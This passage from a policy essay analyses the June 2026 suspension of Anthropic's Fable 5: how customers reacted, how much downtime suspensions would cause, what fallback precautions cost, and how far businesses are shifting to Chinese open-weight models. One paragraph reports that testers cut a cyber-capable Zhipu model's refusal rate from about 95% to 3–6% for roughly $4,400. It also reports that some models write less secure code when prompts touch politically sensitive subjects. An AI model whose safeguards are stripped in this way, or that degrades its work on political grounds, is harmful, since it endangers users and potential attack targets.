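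Zhipu's traffic did not rise in the first three days after the order. It jumped on 16 and 17 June, when the company released GLM-5.2 at a tenth of Fable 5's price. The suspension probably helped, since some Fable 5 users needed a replacement, but a cheap new model would have attracted traffic anyway. Anthropic handled about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, compared with almost 6 trillion in the week of the launch and 4.6 trillion in the week before the launch.

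The OpenRouter figures stop on 29 June, before Fable 5 returned, but payments data suggest Anthropic kept its customers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that the share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%. By August it was 43.8%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

Ramp, a payments company, counts a business as a customer however much it spends, so these figures could hide a slowdown in spending, and there probably was one. Hammond (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, which uses card payments, also found that Anthropic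 retook the lead from OpenAI in July.

Fable 5 itself did less well, accounting for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month back and 11.4% of their spending on the company's models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* attributes this to the price, which was about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had also planned to move Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions to pay-per-use on 8 July (Mehta 2026, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*). A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty over access to Fable, but that uncertainty came from Anthropic's subscription plans, not from the government (Willison 2026).

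Federal policy may still have played some part. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Hammond that the Trump administration's data retention rules had held back adoption of Fable 5. Ramp's figures cover American businesses, so they would not show whether foreign customers, whom the order targeted, left in larger numbers.

### How much downtime suspensions would cause

Software suppliers often promise customers 99.9% availability, which allows just under nine hours of downtime a year. An 18-day suspension uses up about 49 years of that allowance.

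The table uses the lowest and highest suspension rates estimated earlier and assumes every suspension lasts 18 days. The last column assumes the customer can move to another model within four hours.

| Suspensions a year | Average days lost a year | Availability without a fallback | Availability with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (one in 47 months) | 4.6 | 98.7% | 99.99% |
| 1.5 (one in 8 months) | 27 | 92.6% | 99.93% |

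Without a fallback, customers' average availability would be far below 99.9% at either rate. Downtime would also be uneven around the 98.7% average, because most years would have no suspension and a year with one would have 95.1% availability.

These rates count suspensions of any American frontier model, so they overstate the risk to a customer who uses only one. If three developers were equally likely to have a model suspended, each one's customers would lose about 1.5 days of access a year at the lower rate and 9 at the higher. Even then, availability would be only 99.6% or 97.5%.

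Having a fallback model matters much more than how often suspensions happen. Anthropic kept its other models online in June, so a company that had already tested Opus 4.8 on the same work could have switched to it that evening, perhaps with worse results. To maintain 99.9% availability, a company would have to switch within about six hours at the higher suspension rate, but could take more than a day at the lower one. It would have less time in practice, because ordinary technical outages also count towards the allowed downtime.

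Many businesses also use the best model for only a small part of their work. If Fable 5 handles 6% of a company's requests to Anthropic, an 18-day suspension interrupts about 0.3% of its requests for the year. But those may be the hardest requests, which an older model would handle poorly. A fallback model from the same developer would also be unavailable if officials suspended everything the developer sold.

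### Precautions and their costs

Many companies already have a second AI supplier. Okta, which manages employees' sign-ins to software, found that most of its corporate customers used more than one AI platform in June. The share using only one fell by 1.2 percentage points from May, though Okta did not link this to the suspension. But a second subscription isn't necessarily a fallback, because a company that uses Claude for programming and ChatGPT for documents may never have tried either for the other task.

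To switch quickly, a company needs prompts that work on both models, and it needs to test them on real tasks with known good answers. Staff have to repeat the tests whenever either supplier updates its model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their promises to customers, data rules and industry regulations before sending work to a substitute. A bank or hospital that left those checks until the day of a suspension could be offline for weeks even though another model was available.

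Switching to a cheaper fallback model may also save less than the difference in price per token, because the cheaper model may use more tokens. According to the blog post, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000. If GLM-5.2 cost a sixth as much per token, its price would be 83% lower, but it would save only about 56% on the same work.

Contracts can't prevent a suspension, because a supplier has to obey the government, but they can settle who bears the cost. Customers could ask for immediate notice of an order, a refund for lost days and the right to end the contract if the suspension lasts too long. Suppliers often exclude government action from their availability promises, so a customer who doesn't negotiate these terms may get nothing. Greenberg Traurig also warned that a reseller might keep sending a customer's requests to a suspended model. It recommended keeping records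 of when access stopped and which model replaced it.

Keeping records of which staff are foreign nationals is harder to justify. Passports alone don't show whom a restriction would cover, since export rules treat lawful permanent residents like citizens. Treating employees differently by nationality can also create legal problems. The records would have made no difference in June, because Anthropic shut out everyone and Lutnick later let foreign employees of approved institutions back in. They would be useful only if a developer could keep a restricted model online for Americans.

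Whether a fallback is worth paying for depends on the cost of an outage. Suppose a company loses $10,000 for each day offline. At the lower rate, it would lose an average of $46,000 a year if every suspension affected its model, but only about $15,000 if its developer were one of three equally likely targets. A fallback costing $30,000 a year would be worthwhile only in the first case, but at the higher rate it would be worthwhile in both. A fallback also helps with technical failures and price rises, so many companies would want one even if they thought another suspension unlikely.

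### Reactions outside the United States

Foreign customers had more reason than Americans to look for another supplier, because the order explicitly targeted them and some still lacked access to Mythos 5 after the order ended.

In Britain, the MP Al Carns described the disruption to hospitals and companies, but his description did not commit anyone to paying for a British model. The French developer Mistral was still negotiating its new funding in June. European customers may not choose European models anyway. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the German industrial company Siemens was experimenting with moving daily operations to Chinese AI.

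In Asia, companies quickly promoted alternatives. Sakana AI in Japan launched Fugu, a fairly small model that coordinates other models, so its users still depend on those models. The Chinese company 360 launched Tulongfeng, which its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called "China's version of Mythos". According to the blog post, there was little sign that Western programmers had adopted it. Neither company is likely to have developed its product in the few days after the order, so these launches are better evidence of a marketing opportunity than of new investment.

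Larger sums followed, but they are hard to attribute to the order. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August DeepSeek was seeking about $7.4 billion from investors. The company's revenue in the first seven months of the year was about ten times its revenue for all of 2025, which could explain investors' interest without the suspension. Chinese developers also receive state funding and subsidised computing power. None of these examples shows a government committing new money to domestic models because of the June order.

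### Price or fear of losing access

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to worry that the developer will switch it off. The best of these models are now mostly Chinese, and they are also cheap, so a company might choose one to save money or to avoid losing access.

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American businesses' use of these models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had begun their investigation in April, two months before the suspension. They concentrated on three companies, whose use of Chinese models is described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026):

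- Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. One handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original.
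- DoorDash said it had put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one embedded in a larger system might take six months.

Price seems to have been the main attraction of Chinese models. In an April letter, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, as saying that the company relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". DoorDash's technology chief, Andy Fang, said in July that a Moonshot model was cheaper and better. *Two Loops*, a March paper for a US congressional commission (Luong, 2026), linked the spread of Chinese models to their openness and low prices.

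Some companies have moved work away from American models since June, but they have given other reasons. Thomson Reuters built a model from Qwen for document reviews that it had previously run on Claude. Nolan reported that its technology chief, Joel Hron, told customers they could get useful results without using increasingly large and expensive models. The legal software company Harvey built its new model on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and said the model beat Fable 5 on complex legal tasks. By August, analysts and investors were telling Hammond that political uncertainty mattered less than price and performance.

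Ramp's data also show no sudden change after the suspension. The share of AI-spending businesses using platforms that offer open-weight models rose by about 0.26 percentage points a month from January to June, from 4.5% to 5.8%, and by about 0.3 points a month from June to August, when it reached 6.4%. Of the businesses using these platforms in June, 93.2% also paid Anthropic, so most were adding models rather than replacing Claude.

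Forkast argues the opposite, that businesses are turning to Chinese models to get around American limits on access. It reports that Chinese models handled 46.4% of OpenRouter's tokens, against 35.7% for American ones. But OpenRouter mainly attracts developers who want to choose between many models, and token counts give a lot of weight to cheap models. Suppose a company spends $90 on an American model at $10 per million tokens and $10 on a Chinese one at 50 cents. The Chinese model handles 69% of the company's tokens but receives 10% of the company's spending. By the blog post's count, Chinese developers had about two-thirds of OpenRouter's traffic before the June order, so the suspension did not create their lead.

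Fear of losing access may still have influenced some decisions, because companies don't have to publish all their reasons. That influence would be easier to detect if customers paid extra to run a model themselves when a cheaper American service was just as good. Repeated suspensions could make the extra cost worthwhile.

### The chairmen's security warning

The chairmen compared Chinese AI to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen thought AI models would be harder to remove because companies can adapt and rename them, or build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

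They also warned that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. An American developer found it comparable to the version of Mythos that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April. Testers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny. Other researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

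The chairmen want to restrict Chinese models, so their report argues for it. But if they are right about Zhipu's model, American officials have a much weaker reason to suspend a model for reaching the level of the April version of Mythos, since attackers can download Zhipu's instead.

Chinese models would not free customers from government interference either. The chairmen wrote that Beijing had reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company could keep running a model it had already downloaded, which would protect it from a sudden shutdown, but it might not get the next version and could gradually fall behind.

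### Why customers' choices affect future suspensions

If suspensions drive customers to foreign models, the US government has a reason to order fewer suspensions. American developers would lose revenue, and officials would lose some of their influence over how people use AI. Anthropic can block a user it suspects of planning an attack, but nobody can block someone running a downloaded model. The June data show too little switching to foreign models to put much pressure on officials, though several suspensions in a year might cause enough.

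If most businesses took precautions that let them change models within hours, a suspension would cause less public anger, and officials might order one more readily. The suspended developer would probably lose more, because its customers could leave more easily and some would not come back.

Officials could also respond by restricting Chinese models. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. If Congress or the administration agreed, some private companies would lose models they already use, and the number of withdrawals could rise even if officials never suspended another American model.

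An export-control letter would do little to stop Americans from using these models, because the models are coming into the country. But the government could order American cloud companies to stop hosting them. Nolan reported in August that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host Kimi K3. If they agreed, an order to those three companies could cut off many American users at once. Businesses running their own copies could continue until a law or order required them to stop, and DoorDash's estimate suggests some would then need months to comply.

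American open-weight models would give customers another way to avoid both Chinese suppliers and sudden shutdowns. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines are among the companies releasing them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to encourage their use. If these models became capable enough to alarm officials, the government would find it hard to keep exempting open-weight models from its pre-release reviews.
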